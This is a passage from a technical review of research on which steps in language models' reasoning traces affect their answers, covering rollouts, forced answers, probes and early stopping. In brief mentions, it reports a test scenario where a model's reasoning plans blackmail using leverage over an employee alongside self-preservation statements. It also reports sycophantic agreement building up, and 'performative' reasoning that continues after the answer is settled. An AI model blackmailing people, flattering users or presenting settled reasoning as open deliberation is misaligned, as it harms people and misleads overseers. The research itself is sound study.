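Bogdan and colleagues took their 20 traces from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B's attempts at problems in MATH, a collection of competition questions. They had GPT-4o sort the sentences into eight types. Most of the examples below come from a single trace.

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Problem setup | "I need to find out how many bits the base-16 number 66666 has" |
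| Plan generation | "Let's try that approach to cross-verify." |
| Fact retrieval | "I know that 2¹⁸ = 262,144" |
| Active computation | "So, 6×65536=393216" |
| Uncertainty management, including backtracking | "Wait, is that always the case?" |
| Result consolidation | "That's five digits in total." |
| Self-checking | "Wait, let me check my calculations again." |
| Final answer emission | "Therefore, the answer is" |

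About 33% of the sentences were calculations, 20% recalled facts, 16% made plans and 14% expressed doubt.

Calculations had the largest effect on forced answers, which tend to change when the model writes down the number it needs. Plans and doubts mattered more in rollouts, where a model with a sound plan can make up for a lost line of arithmetic by multiplying in a different order or doing the same sum a sentence later. A lost plan is harder to recover. Bogdan and colleagues found that resampling a calculation usually produced another calculation, while resampling a plan often produced a different type of sentence.

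A sentence's position in the trace may explain part of the ranking. Final answers come about 90% of the way through on average, and self-checks come mostly in the second half. By then many rollouts already agree, so no sentence can change the answer distribution much, and both types score low. Problem setup comes about 10% of the way through and scores fairly high, although restating a question seems unlikely to affect the answer much. Comparing sentences that have similar answer distributions just before them would be a fairer test.

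The ranking was similar for a second model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B. This is limited confirmation, since both models were tested on the same problems and both learned from DeepSeek's R1.

### From 20 bits to 19

One trace shows how a plan can matter more than the calculation that follows it. The question is how many binary digits, or bits, the hexadecimal (base-16) number 66666 has. The correct answer is 19. Each hexadecimal digit corresponds to four bits, which suggests 5 × 4 = 20, but the first 6 is 0110 in binary, and its leading zero doesn't count.

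| Sentences | What the model writes |
|---|---|
| 2–8 | Each digit is four bits, so the answer is 20 |
| 9–12 | It doubts this, repeats 20, and considers whether a leading zero matters |
| 13 | It proposes converting the number to decimal |
| 14–33 | It converts the number and gets 419,430 |
| 34–41 | This lies between 2¹⁸ and 2¹⁹, so the answer is 19 |
| 42–63 | It notices the conflict with 20, repeats the arithmetic and gets 19 again |
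| 64–73 | It works out that leading zeros may explain the difference |

The share of rollouts with the correct answer falls steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then jumps at sentence 13, which introduces the decimal conversion and has the highest counterfactual importance in the trace. The conversion helped because it gave the model a second way to reach an answer, without counting four bits per digit. Accuracy was still falling at sentence 12, although a reader might well have picked that sentence as the key insight because it mentions the leading zero.

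Bogdan and colleagues list five sentences that the model wrote in place of sentence 13 in other rollouts. Three led to wrong answers, including one that began converting the digits separately and wrote 6 as 0110, with the misleading zero. The other two led to the correct answer. One of these proposed converting the number to decimal, which means the same as sentence 13, so a good filter for meaning should exclude it from the comparison.

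Forced answers don't reveal this turn, because 20 is the only answer in the text immediately after sentence 13, and 19 doesn't appear until sentence 41. A researcher using them would therefore tend to credit the calculation that produced 19 instead of the decision to do that calculation.

### How one sentence leads to another

The effect on the final answer doesn't show what happened in between. Bogdan and colleagues therefore also measured how much each sentence changes the chance that a particular later sentence appears:

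importance(i → j) = P(match for j | sentence i kept) − P(match for j | resampled from i)

A rollout contains a match if any of its sentences has a similarity score of at least 0.8 with sentence j. The result is positive if sentence i makes sentence j more likely and negative if it makes sentence j less likely.

They applied it to a trace in which the model works out how many more 4s than 8s appear in the page numbers of a book numbered from 1 to 488. The model missed one 4 in the units place, so it counted 187 fours instead of 188. It counted 98 eights and got a difference of 89, but the correct answer is 90.

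Stating the difference of 89 made the model 24 percentage points more likely to write "Wait, that seems quite a large difference." That sentence made it 32 points more likely to go through its steps again. A later sentence proposed checking the 4s in the hundreds place, where the count was already correct, and raised the chance of the trace's final-answer sentence by 41 points. These links show what prompted the checking, which failed to find the error.

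With 100 rollouts in each group, the standard error can be as high as 7 points. A link of 30 or 40 points is therefore convincing, but some of the links Bogdan and colleagues describe are only 6 to 12 points and need caution. Their baseline is all rollouts from before sentence i, including those in which the model writes much the same sentence again. As with advantage, this makes the effects of predictable sentences look smaller.

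### How often a single step matters

Du and colleagues studied a broader set of 180 problems from the AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AIME 2026 and AMC 2023 competitions, MATH500 and the grade-school set GSM8K. They sampled ten responses per problem from each of three Qwen3 models, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Thinking mode, which makes the model reason at length before it responds, was off for these samples. They tested it only on the smallest model, with problems from AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GSM8K.

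For the smallest model with thinking off, 1.8% of steps on five of the benchmarks were consequential (a clear jump of more than 10 points), as were 2.3% of steps on AMC 2023. With thinking on, the share on AIME 2024 was about 0.5%. Traces are much longer with thinking on, so the difference per response is smaller. Responses had about 1.3 consequential steps with thinking off and 0.8 with it on, though the mixes of problems differ. The tests miss many small effects, so these figures are best read as minimums.

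Consequential steps can be rare and still appear in most traces. On the AIME problems, almost every response from the non-thinking models had at least one. Such responses were less common on GSM8K and MATH500, where the models were more accurate. This is partly because the steps cannot raise an answer's probability much if it is nearly certain from the start.

The leading types of step also differed between correct and incorrect responses. These are the types with the highest share of consequential steps for the 1.7-billion-parameter model:

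| Thinking mode | Correct responses | Incorrect responses |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Expressing doubt, self-checking | Stating the final answer |
| On | Calculating, expressing doubt | Stating the final answer, though several other types also matter |

Du and colleagues see the result for incorrect responses as a sign that the non-thinking model often makes up an answer at the end instead of working towards it. For correct responses in the same mode, the estimates for doubt and self-checking are less certain because the model writes few such steps. With thinking on, the leading step type for correct responses was doubt on both AIME sets and calculation on GSM8K.

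A step's type is weak evidence of whether that step matters. In a geometry problem, the thinking model wrote "maybe I made an error in the problem setup" and, 85 steps later, "maybe my error is in the coordinate assignment for point A". Both are self-checks in nearly the same words. The general one had no effect on the probability of the model's final answer, which was correct. The specific one uncovered a sign error in the position of a point and raised the probability from about 52% to 94%. A reader who didn't know where the error was would have little reason to choose the specific check over the general one.

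### Six shapes of a trajectory

Du and colleagues also classified whole responses by how the value changes along the trace. They call a value high if at least 32 of the 50 rollouts reach the chosen answer, a threshold at which the true value is very likely above 0.5.

| Pattern | How the value changes |
|---|---|
| High throughout | High at every step |
| Gradual climb | Starts low and ends high, with no single step covering half the climb |
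| Sudden climb | Starts low and ends high, with one step covering at least half the climb |
| Dip and recover | Starts and ends high, but falls below high in between |
| Reached high but ends low | High at some point, but not at the end |
| Never high | Not high at any step |

When the chosen outcome is the correct answer, its probability stayed high throughout in 24% of responses without thinking mode and 61% with it. With thinking off, moving from the 1.7-billion to the 8-billion-parameter model raised this share from 25% to 39%. Nearly all of the increase came from responses in which the probability would otherwise never have been high. Du and colleagues conclude that thinking and scale help mainly because more problems are "effectively solved before the response begins", since few additional responses recovered partway through.

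Much of the gain is present before the first step, but the model may still need its reasoning. The value at the prompt is the chance that the model succeeds after doing all its reasoning, so the average of this value over a set of problems is the model's accuracy on them, and any gain in accuracy raises it. A model that needs 300 steps to solve a problem, and always completes them correctly, would have a high value throughout. The result does show that the gains came largely from problems on which the model went from usually failing to usually succeeding. If thinking had instead raised many problems from a 10% chance of success to 40%, the value would have climbed during the successful traces. To find out whether the model can answer without the reasoning, a researcher would need to force an answer at the prompt.

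Wrong answers usually became likely only during the trace. The probability of the model's eventual wrong answer was high throughout in only 1% to 3% of the non-thinking models' incorrect responses, compared with 12% of the thinking model's. It climbed suddenly in 48% to 56% of the non-thinking models' incorrect responses and gradually in 39% to 46%. For the thinking model, it climbed suddenly in 24% and gradually in 59%. Trace length may account for some of this difference, because the thinking model's traces have far more steps, and a climb spread over more steps is less likely to have one that covers half of it.

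### Why the two studies disagree

Both groups found that expressions of doubt matter in traces that reach the right answer, but they disagree about the other types of step. Bogdan and colleagues found high scores for plans but not for calculations or self-checks, while the leading types for Du and colleagues include calculations and self-checks but not plans.

The choice of measure probably doesn't explain the result for calculations. Du and colleagues used advantage, which shrinks the effects of predictable steps such as calculations, yet calculation was still a leading type in correct responses with thinking on.

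Differences between the models are a more likely explanation. Du and colleagues sampled their 1.7-billion-parameter thinking model at a temperature of 1.0, while Bogdan and colleagues sampled their 14-billion-parameter main model at 0.6. A small model sampled with more randomness will probably make more arithmetic mistakes, so getting a calculation right has a larger effect on its chance of reaching the correct answer.

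Step size may explain the result for self-checks. A sentence such as "let me check my calculations again" only announces a check. A paragraph can include both the announcement and the correction, and its measured effect then reflects both. Similarly, a paragraph that contains a plan and its first calculation can have only one label, and the labeling model may label it a calculation.

The studies also summarize effects differently. Bogdan and colleagues average the importance of all sentences of a type, while Du and colleagues count how many steps exceed a threshold. A type with a few very large effects could therefore rank high on the average but low on the count. Final answers are especially hard to compare because Bogdan and colleagues had only about 20 sentences of that type, or 0.7% of their sentences.

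Computing both measures on the same rollouts would settle much of this. Du and colleagues did not test counterfactual importance because it is hard to decide when two steps really differ.

### Larger models

*The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied models with up to 70 billion parameters, using 128 rollouts per prefix. It tracked the probability of a correct answer along correct traces from AIME 2024, leaving out questions that a model always solved. The researchers looked for sharp changes in this probability rather than sorting steps into types. They call sharp rises insights when the reason is clear, and sharp falls tangents. They also describe late spikes, where the probability stays close to zero until near the end of the trace, and steady rises, where it increases without notable falls.

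| Model | Steady rise | Sharp rise | Sharp fall | Late spike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45% | 40% | 5% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42% | 62% | 9.5% | 14% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15% | 46% | 33% | 6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 17% | 37% | 40% | 5% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, reasoning | 15% | 55% | 41% | 10% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning | 36% | 36% | 18% | 0% |

Sharp rises are common at every model size, which supports the view that a few steps account for much of the difficulty. Comparisons between models are less reliable because each model has its own set of questions that it doesn't always solve, and the larger models' sets are probably harder.

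Some of the rises came from recognizable insights, such as noticing that two variables were interchangeable, and others came from steps that look trivial. In one trace, Qwen2.5-1.5B gained little from completing most of what seemed to be the hard part of a problem. The larger obstacle was calculating one quantity from another and adding the two. Bachmann and colleagues associate late spikes almost entirely with lucky guesses, which fits Du and colleagues' evidence that non-thinking models sometimes settle on an answer only at the end.

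Sharp drops in accuracy after a model has found the right answer seem to be rare on easier problems. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) takes 379 traces from a 1.5-billion-parameter model on MATH problems, cuts each at the first checkpoint where the model has the correct answer, and samples four continuations from there. All four kept the answer in 348 cases. For the 12 traces that had originally ended in a wrong answer, only 48% of new continuations stayed correct, compared with 98% for the rest.

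Atri and Luo (2026), in *Expanding LLM Reasoning*, asked whether knowing the important steps would help a model use extra computation effectively. They restarted traces from every eligible step for nine models on six benchmarks. Restart points chosen with one set of rollouts did better than evenly spaced ones on a separate set, by about 4 percentage points in one test, so the differences between steps are real. But the best steps were hard to predict, and a trained selector showed no detectable advantage over always restarting from the last eligible steps.

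### Other kinds of task

Plans can also matter outside mathematics. In Macar and colleagues' blackmail scenario, plans and sentences that identified leverage over the employee had more effect than statements about self-preservation.

Du and colleagues tested the thinking version of Qwen3-1.7B on 100 forum posts in which people asked whether they had behaved badly. They found at least one consequential step in 58% of responses, and 5% of all steps were consequential. The higher share of steps may partly reflect the shorter traces, which averaged 19 sentences. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) uses more than 200,000 rollouts from four models to study agreement with users, and finds that the tendency to agree builds gradually as the model writes. It could therefore be a mistake to look for one decisive sentence behind this kind of behavior.

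Computer code may also have fewer decisive steps. *Beyond Uniform Credit* (2026) gives more weight in training to parts of a response whose removal lowers the chance of the correct answer, but this brought no consistent benefit on programming problems. After 250 training steps, the weighted model solved 51.3% of the problems and the ordinary one 54.2%. One proposed explanation is that a program works only if many parts are right at once. However, the method searched for equations and calculations, so it may have missed the loops and conditions that matter in code.

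With agents, which take actions and receive results from tools, much of the outcome can depend on the final step. *Divergent Paths* (2026) resamples only the final diagnosis in AgentClinic, a simulated medical task, keeping everything the agent had already asked and learned. Each agent's test covers 20 cases, with ten runs per case and ten new diagnoses per run. The earlier steps mostly determined whether the diagnosis was correct, but in a substantial minority of the weaker models' runs, the new diagnoses were correct about half the time.

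Finding an influential earlier step is harder, because a new action can return different information and change every later choice. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) notes that a step can have almost no direct effect on a decision but a large total effect through the actions that follow. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) points out that resampling one step also redraws all the random steps after it. If a failed run succeeds when an investigator restarts it from step 3, the new step 3 may have helped, or a later step may have gone better by chance. The investigator also needs reruns that keep the original step 3, to see how often the agent would have succeeded without the change.

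## Measuring how settled the answer is mid-reasoning

If a model's answer is effectively settled by the end of its first paragraph, the later pages did not drive it, even if they read like careful deliberation. A researcher can check how settled the answer is at a given point in the reasoning by stopping the model there and making it answer at once, by letting it continue from there many times, or by reading the answer from its activations, the numbers that pass between the network's layers.

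### Three readings of one prefix

This example turns the earlier question of how many multiples of 3 there are from 0 to 99 into a multiple-choice question with the options 32, 33, 34 and 35. The correct answer is 34. The figures are invented and extend the earlier ones.

| Prefix ends | Forced answers that are 34 | Rollouts that end in 34 | Probability of 34 according to a probe |
|---|---|---|---|
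| Just before the step about zero | 55% | 75% | 70% |
| Just after "99 divided by 3 is 33." | 15% | 40% | 35% |

In the second row, the model nearly always answers 33, the last number in its text, when forced to answer at once. This makes the answer look settled, but 33 is wrong, and 40% of rollouts still end in 34 because the later reasoning often takes zero into account.

A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict something from a model's activations. Researchers often train one by recording the activations at many prefixes and labeling each prefix with the final answer in its trace. That answer is a single draw from the answer distribution at the prefix, so a perfect probe would give the same percentages as an unlimited number of rollouts. A real probe only approximates these percentages, but it takes very little compute to run after training. If it were trained on forced answers,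 it would estimate the first column of the table instead. *Calibrated Reading of Latent Reasoning and Communication* (2026) distinguishes these targets with separate questions about the same internal state: whether continuing will lead to a correct answer, whether an answer forced now would be correct, and which answer the model will finally give.

Entropy, H = −Σ p(a) ln p(a), is a common way to summarize the rollouts in one number. It is zero when every rollout gives the same answer. For a 40/60 split between two answers, it is 0.67, close to the two-answer maximum of 0.69. *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026) estimates entropy from 16 rollouts per prefix and notes that such estimates are biased. They tend to be too low, by roughly (k − 1)/(2N) for k possible answers and N rollouts, because small samples miss rare answers. With four answers and 16 rollouts, the estimate is about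 0.09 too low, so the answer looks a little more settled than it is.

### Forced answers come from an unusual prompt

Interrupting a calculation with "Therefore, the final answer is" produces off-policy text, meaning text the model would not plausibly have written at that point. A forced answer can differ from the rollouts' answers because the model skips its remaining reasoning and because it has to respond to a prompt unlike anything it would normally write.

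Wang and Zhu (2026), in *The Detection-Extraction Gap*, compared sampled continuations with forced answers at the same prefixes. They cut each trace at nine points and sampled eight continuations from each point. For Qwen3-32B in thinking mode on MATH-500, at least six of the eight continuations were correct for 70% of problems when the trace was cut 10% of the way through. Forced answers at the same point were correct for 34%. For example, when the problem was to compute 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … + 99 − 100, all eight continuations reached the correct answer, −50, but the forced answer was 50. Continuing succeeded and forcing failed on 208 of the 500 problems, which is 42% of the total and about 59% of those the model could solve by continuing.

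The rollouts don't establish Wang and Zhu's conclusion that models know the answer before they can say it, because a model that continues from the 10% mark can still do the other 90% of the reasoning. On MATH-500, fresh attempts from the prompt alone did nearly as well, so the first tenth of the trace had added little. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fresh attempts scored 14 to 20 points lower than continuations from prefixes, so the existing text evidently helped there.

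Their comparison of different prompts is more informative about the second reason. Forced answers fell 39 to 45 points short of the rollouts with wordings that opened an answer box, and 56 to 94 points short with other wordings. Every wording cuts off the same amount of reasoning, so the difference must come from the prompt. The shortfall also shrank along the trace, from 54 points at the 10% mark to less than 5 at the 70% mark.

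Without an answer box, a model may also keep reasoning in the answer section. In *OS-Pruner* (2026), this happened with some models whose reasoning had been cut very short. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B did it often, while GPT-OSS-20B gave only its answer. Anyone using forced answers should try several wordings, limit the length of the reply, and report how often the model gives a valid answer.

### Reasoning Theater

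In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model's text reveals its answer as early as its activations do. They studied two large open models, the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, on two sets of multiple-choice questions. MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of the MMLU exam questions, mostly tests recall, while GPQA-Diamond usually takes several steps of reasoning.

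At each point in a trace, the researchers predicted the model's final answer in three ways: by using a probe on its activations, by forcing the model to answer at that point, and by having another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far. The probe had to combine activations from many tokens to be accurate. On R1's MMLU-Redux traces, such a probe was right 88% of the time on average, but one that used a single token was right only 32% of the time, barely above chance. A probe trained on random labels scored 28%.

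On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answers were accurate almost from the start, while the reader reached similar accuracy only later. Boppana and colleagues call this performative reasoning, because the model continues to write as if it were undecided. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started near chance and improved together. To compare the methods numerically, the researchers divided the traces into twentieths, measured how fast each method's accuracy rose in each twentieth, and averaged the differences between these rates.

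| Model and questions | Probe compared with reader | Forced answer compared with reader |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

A score near zero means that the two accuracies rise at the same rate, though one can still be higher throughout. The instructions given to the reader, Gemini, also widen the gap. Gemini was told not to solve the question itself and to answer "N/A" unless the text favored an option, so it measured when the text starts to indicate an answer. A reader allowed to use its own knowledge could often predict R1's answer to an easy exam question from the question alone.

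One question was about the meaning of the term "New World Order". The probe gave R1's eventual answer a probability above 90% before the reasoning began, yet R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. On a question about Python, the probe first favored the correct answer for Python 2. The probe switched 38 steps in, when R1's reasoning identified the question as being about Python 3.

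Boppana and colleagues report that moments where the model backtracks, reconsiders or has a sudden realization occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in the probe's reading, but their counts support a weaker claim. In R1's MMLU-Redux traces where the probe stayed above 90% throughout, 2.0% of steps were such moments, compared with 4.5% in the other traces. For GPT-OSS, the figures were 5.3% and 9.6%. So a model that writes "wait" is more likely to be unsure, but it also writes this when the probe's reading stays high. On MMLU-Redux, R1 was about twice as likely to reconsider within ten steps of a shift in the probe's reading, but this did not hold on GPQA-Diamond, and the results depended on the length of the window.

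A probe may find information that the model doesn't use. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) trains probes to predict yes-or-no answers from the last token before the reasoning starts, then alters the activations to see whether the answers change to match. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) removes the part of the activations that points to the answer. This changed whether the model was correct in up to 23% of cases for Qwen2.5-7B on MATH-500, and up to 55% for a 32-billion-parameter R1 distillation on logic puzzles. These interventions can link what a probe finds to the model's behavior, provided that removing some other part of the activations has less effect.

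### The commitment boundary

Scalena and colleagues used forced answers to look for the point where a trace settles. They studied GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-14B and Gemma-4-26B on MATH-500, AIME 2025, GPQA-Diamond and ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles. After each sentence i, they closed the reasoning, opened an answer box and recorded pᵢ, the probability of the answer that the full trace leads to. The *commitment boundary* is the sentence with the largest increase:

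i* = the i that maximizes pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁

If p is 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.85 and 0.90 after successive sentences, the boundary is the sentence that raises it from 0.20 to 0.85. For GPT-OSS-20B on MATH-500, the largest increase in a trace was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The boundary came after 13% to 23% of the tokens for Gemma and after 43% to 68% for GPT-OSS, depending on the task.

Before the boundary, many traces passed through other answers that the model would have given with some confidence, about 0.69 on average for GPT-OSS on MATH-500. Traces with these intermediate guesses were more than twice as long as those without. Separate traces on the same problem tended to pass through the same guesses, which suggests that the guesses are stages of the work rather than random noise.

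Scalena and colleagues call the sentences after the boundary *epiphenomenal*, meaning that they accompany the answer without affecting it. To test this, they corrupted numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's traces on AIME 2025 by adding or subtracting up to 5, then forced the model to answer. In one condition, they kept only the text up to the boundary and corrupted numbers there. In the other, they kept the whole trace and corrupted only numbers after the boundary.

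| Share of numbers corrupted | Answer survives, corruption before the boundary | Answer survives, corruption after it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

### Whether the later steps have an effect

The truncation results show that the text up to the boundary is enough to produce the answer, but the later text can still influence it. Corrupting half of the later numbers changed the answer in 28% of cases, even though the intact text before the boundary would have produced the original answer by itself.

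The two conditions also differ in how much of the original reasoning was left for the model to use. When Scalena and colleagues corrupted the early text, they removed the later text, so the model had nothing from which to recover the answer. When they corrupted the later text, the whole original derivation was still there. Corrupting the early numbers while keeping the rest of the trace would be a fairer comparison, and might well damage the answer less.

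Scalena and colleagues dropped traces where the model was already right without reasoning, and those where confidence in the correct answer rose by less than 0.5 over the whole trace. Every remaining trace therefore contains a substantial rise. That rise has a largest step even if confidence climbs in tiny steps, so the 4.6-to-1 ratio is much better evidence of a sharp transition than the existence of a boundary.

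The definition also relies on hindsight, because it uses the trace's final answer. If a model becomes confident in 33, reconsiders and ends with 34, the 33 counts as an intermediate guess, and the boundary probably falls at the later switch to 34. Someone watching the model write 33 would not know that a switch was coming. The answer therefore stays the same after the boundary partly by construction. Rollouts from just after the boundary would test this stability directly, because the model could reach a different answer in each one. In *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, similar rollouts usually kept a newly found correct answer.

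Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, found something similar for a small Qwen3 model. In 1,000 traces, the forced answer was already right before 43% of the paragraphs that expressed doubt, and in 97% of those cases the check left it unchanged. Vitenko also altered the model's activations at paragraph breaks to steer it away from such checks. On grade-school problems, this cut token use by 46% and accuracy by 0.8 points. On competition problems, accuracy fell by 3 to 7 points, including with larger Qwen3 models. Many checks are redundant, but discouraging all of them apparently loses some correct answers. Scalena and colleagues warn that the answer prompt is an intervention, and that later steps may have uses that forced answers don't reveal.

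### Answers that exist before the reasoning

In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) studied a 32-billion-parameter model trained to predict news events. They forced it to answer without reasoning by closing its reasoning section while it was still empty, then compared each forced answer with the answers from ten ordinary runs on the same question. The forced answer matched the most common ordinary answer on 67% of the test questions, and on 64% and 56% of two sets of less familiar questions. Reasoning raised accuracy on the test questions by only 1.9 points. When the forced answer was wrong, reasoning corrected it 4% of the time and made the model more certain of the same wrong answer 72% of the time.

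Sarfati and colleagues conclude that forecasts are largely fixed before reasoning begins. This fits about two-thirds of the questions, and some of the mismatches in the rest are probably ordinary sampling variation. In a smaller model from the same family, even at a temperature of 0.2, only 66% of runs on a question gave that question's most common answer. Reasoning may also help less with forecasting than with most tasks, because a model can't deduce an event that its sources don't mention. The smaller model was right on 86% to 94% of questions when the news articles in its prompt contained the answer, and on about 30% when they didn't.

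### Difficulty or model family

Boppana and colleagues think early commitment depends mainly on how hard the question is, while Scalena and colleagues think the model family matters more. Other evidence suggests that the task matters a lot. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) forced an answer after every sentence of reasoning from four Qwen3 models and from GPT-OSS-20B at two levels of reasoning effort. They counted the traces in which the answer never changed from the one the model gave with no reasoning.

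| Task | Qwen3 models | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|
| Numeric answers in mathematics | 18–31% | 8–10% |
| Multiple-choice questions | 51–68% | 50–56% |
| Writing a search query | 54–69% | 75–88% |
| Choosing a tool | 96–99% | 87–93% |

How often the answer changes varies much more between tasks than between models, and the effect of model family depends on the task. GPT-OSS changed its answer more often than Qwen3 on numeric problems and less often on search queries. Part of the difference between tasks comes from the format, since an answer is less likely to change when there are only a few options. Brief changes also inflate the counts. When Datta and colleagues ignored changes that lasted only a few sentences, the average number of changes on numeric problems fell from 7–14 per trace to 1–3.

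Safety decisions resemble tool choice in this respect. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026), the decision to refuse or comply was the same with and without thinking for 70% to 97% of prompts, depending on the model and the prompt set.

Within a single benchmark, answers also settle later on harder problems. Wang and Zhu called an answer recoverable once most continuations from a prefix were correct. On MATH-500, this happened 13% of the way through the trace for the easiest problems and 63% for the hardest. That is close to what we would expect from accuracy alone, because when a model usually fails a problem, most continuations from the start of the trace are wrong.

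Much of the disagreement may come from which traces each group kept. Scalena and colleagues dropped every trace where the model was right without reasoning, which removed the easy questions on which Boppana and colleagues found the most performative reasoning. The remaining questions span a narrower range of difficulty, so difficulty can have less effect on the results.

Measuring position as a share of the trace also biases the comparison toward the model-family explanation. If a model spends a long time checking its work, its answer will appear to settle early as a percentage of the trace, however long it took to find. In Wang and Zhu's data, Qwen3-32B's answers became recoverable after 25% of the trace with thinking on and 39% with it off. But the traces averaged 2,878 tokens with thinking on and 698 with it off, so the thinking model took more tokens to reach that point, roughly 720 compared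 with 270. The task and its difficulty probably determine much of whether an answer is settled at the start, while the model family has more influence on how much the model writes after settling. Checking this would require unfiltered traces from several families on the same problems, with positions measured in both tokens and percentages.

### Confidence and correctness

If 95% of rollouts end in 33, which is incorrect, the model will almost certainly give that wrong answer. All three readings can describe what the model will say without showing whether it is right. *CALIBER* (2026) makes a related distinction for the confidence that models state in words. Before reasoning, the relevant probability is that the model will solve the problem. After reasoning, it is the probability that the particular answer it reached is correct.

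A confidence measure is calibrated if answers with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. The usual score, expected calibration error, sorts N answers into bins by confidence and averages the mismatch:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy in bin b − average confidence in bin b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b. Sarfati and colleagues found an error of 0.093 for the stated confidence of their 8-billion-parameter forecaster and 0.044 for a probe. When the model's stated confidence was 93%, its answers were right 70% of the time. The probe mainly corrected the scale of the confidence and was no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. When a right answer was paired with a wrong one, both measures were higher for the right one about 76% of the time.

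In a test on competition mathematics, Sarfati and colleagues compared a probe with the stated confidence of a model trained to report it. After they rescaled the stated confidence using other data, its error was 0.125, slightly below the probe's 0.143. The probe still separated right answers from wrong ones better, with a score of 0.93 compared with 0.87 for the best alternative.

Probes can also be informative partway through a trace. Boppana and colleagues found that the probe for R1 was well calibrated on both sets of questions, but the probe for GPT-OSS was overconfident on GPQA-Diamond, which was not in the probe's training data. *What Am I Missing?* (2026) reports Brier scores of 0.157 for a probe on Qwen3-1.7B and 0.121 for one on Qwen3-14B. A Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the result. These scores are hard to interpret without the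 models' accuracy, because if a model is right 80% of the time, predicting 80% for every question already scores 0.16.

More reasoning can make confidence less reliable. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) found that, on questions models answered wrongly at every level of reasoning effort, going from low to high effort raised the calibration error by 7 points for OpenAI's o3-mini and 2 points for Claude, because the models grew more confident in their wrong answers. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) concludes that a model's reported confidence reflects how committed it is to an answer more than whether the answer is correct. It also found that models forced to answer 95% of the way through a trace often had not yet converged on one option, so not every answer can be assumed to settle by the middle.

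### Stopping the model early

If the rest of a trace adds nothing, a system can save tokens by cutting it off. Boppana and colleagues report that stopping when the probe is confident saves up to 80% of R1's tokens on MMLU-Redux and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy. In their more detailed results, the savings are 68% and 50%, with 97% of the original accuracy retained on each benchmark. The figures differ because the savings depend on the confidence threshold for stopping.

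Scalena and colleagues trained probes to detect the commitment boundary. On MATH-500, stopping GPT-OSS-20B at the first detection saved 39% of tokens and kept 89% of its accuracy. Waiting for five detections in a row saved 26% and kept 98%. On the logic puzzles, accuracy fell from 97% to 86% while token use fell by only 6%.

*Stop When Reasoning Converges* (Min, Vaccarino and colleagues, 2026) compares several stopping rules on five benchmarks. DEER stops the reasoning when the model's confidence in a forced answer is high enough. PUMA, the paper's own method, waits until the reasoning starts to repeat itself, then checks that the forced answer is stable and that the model's confidence in it is high.

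| Stopping rule | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B: accuracy | Tokens saved | Qwen3-30B: accuracy | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.0% | 0% | 81.7% | 0% |
| Successive forced answers agree | 35.1% | 81.9% | 23.2% | 90.9% |
| Confident forced answer (DEER) | 57.9% | 21.5% | 81.3% | 22.4% |
| Repetition, then confidence and stability (PUMA) | 60.2% | 35.6% | 82.5% | 28.2% |

Agreement between successive forced answers is a very poor sign that an answer is right, because neighboring prefixes share nearly all their text and often produce the same mistake. Min and colleagues note that either agreement or confidence can trigger a stop while the model is still exploring or correcting itself. *Efficient Test-Time Scaling via Temporal Reasoning Aggregation* (2026) reports that on hard mathematics, stopping based on confidence at a single step gave 44% accuracy, compared with 55% for full reasoning.

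Harder problems also make it less clear where to stop. In *TERMINATOR* (2026), a trained detector's confidence rose sharply at the stopping point on MATH-500 and programming problems, but not on AIME 2025 or GPQA, where the model may still need to correct itself. *Conformal Thinking* (2026) sets the stopping threshold based on how much risk the user will accept, and counts premature stops separately from wasted steps.

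Accuracy can stay the same under early stopping even if the discarded steps affected individual answers. If stopping early turns 5% of answers from right to wrong and another 5% from wrong to right, accuracy is unchanged although one answer in ten is different. Wang and Zhu found 29 problems on which Qwen3-8B reached the correct answer, then replaced it with a wrong one later in the trace. Stopping early kept those answers correct because it removed the steps that changed them. A study of influence should therefore compare answers trace by trace, and sample several rollouts from each stopping point to separate the effect of stopping from chance.

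## Removing or inserting a sentence

Early stopping removes everything after a certain point in a trace. The simplest way to find out what one sentence contributes is to delete it and see whether the answer changes. Often the answer stays the same, even when it depends on the idea in the deleted sentence.

### Why deletions often show nothing

In the counting example, suppose the base trace contains "Zero is a multiple of 3 too" and, ten sentences later, "33 plus one for zero makes 34." Deleting the first sentence and keeping the rest will probably not change the answer, because the second sentence still contains the idea. Deleting the first sentence and sampling new text from that point may not change the answer either, because the model often generates the idea again.

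Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, changed single steps in mathematical traces from five open models and left the rest of each trace intact. They tried four changes:

- deleting the step
- replacing it with filler of the same length, beginning "Let me think..."
- replacing it with a paraphrase
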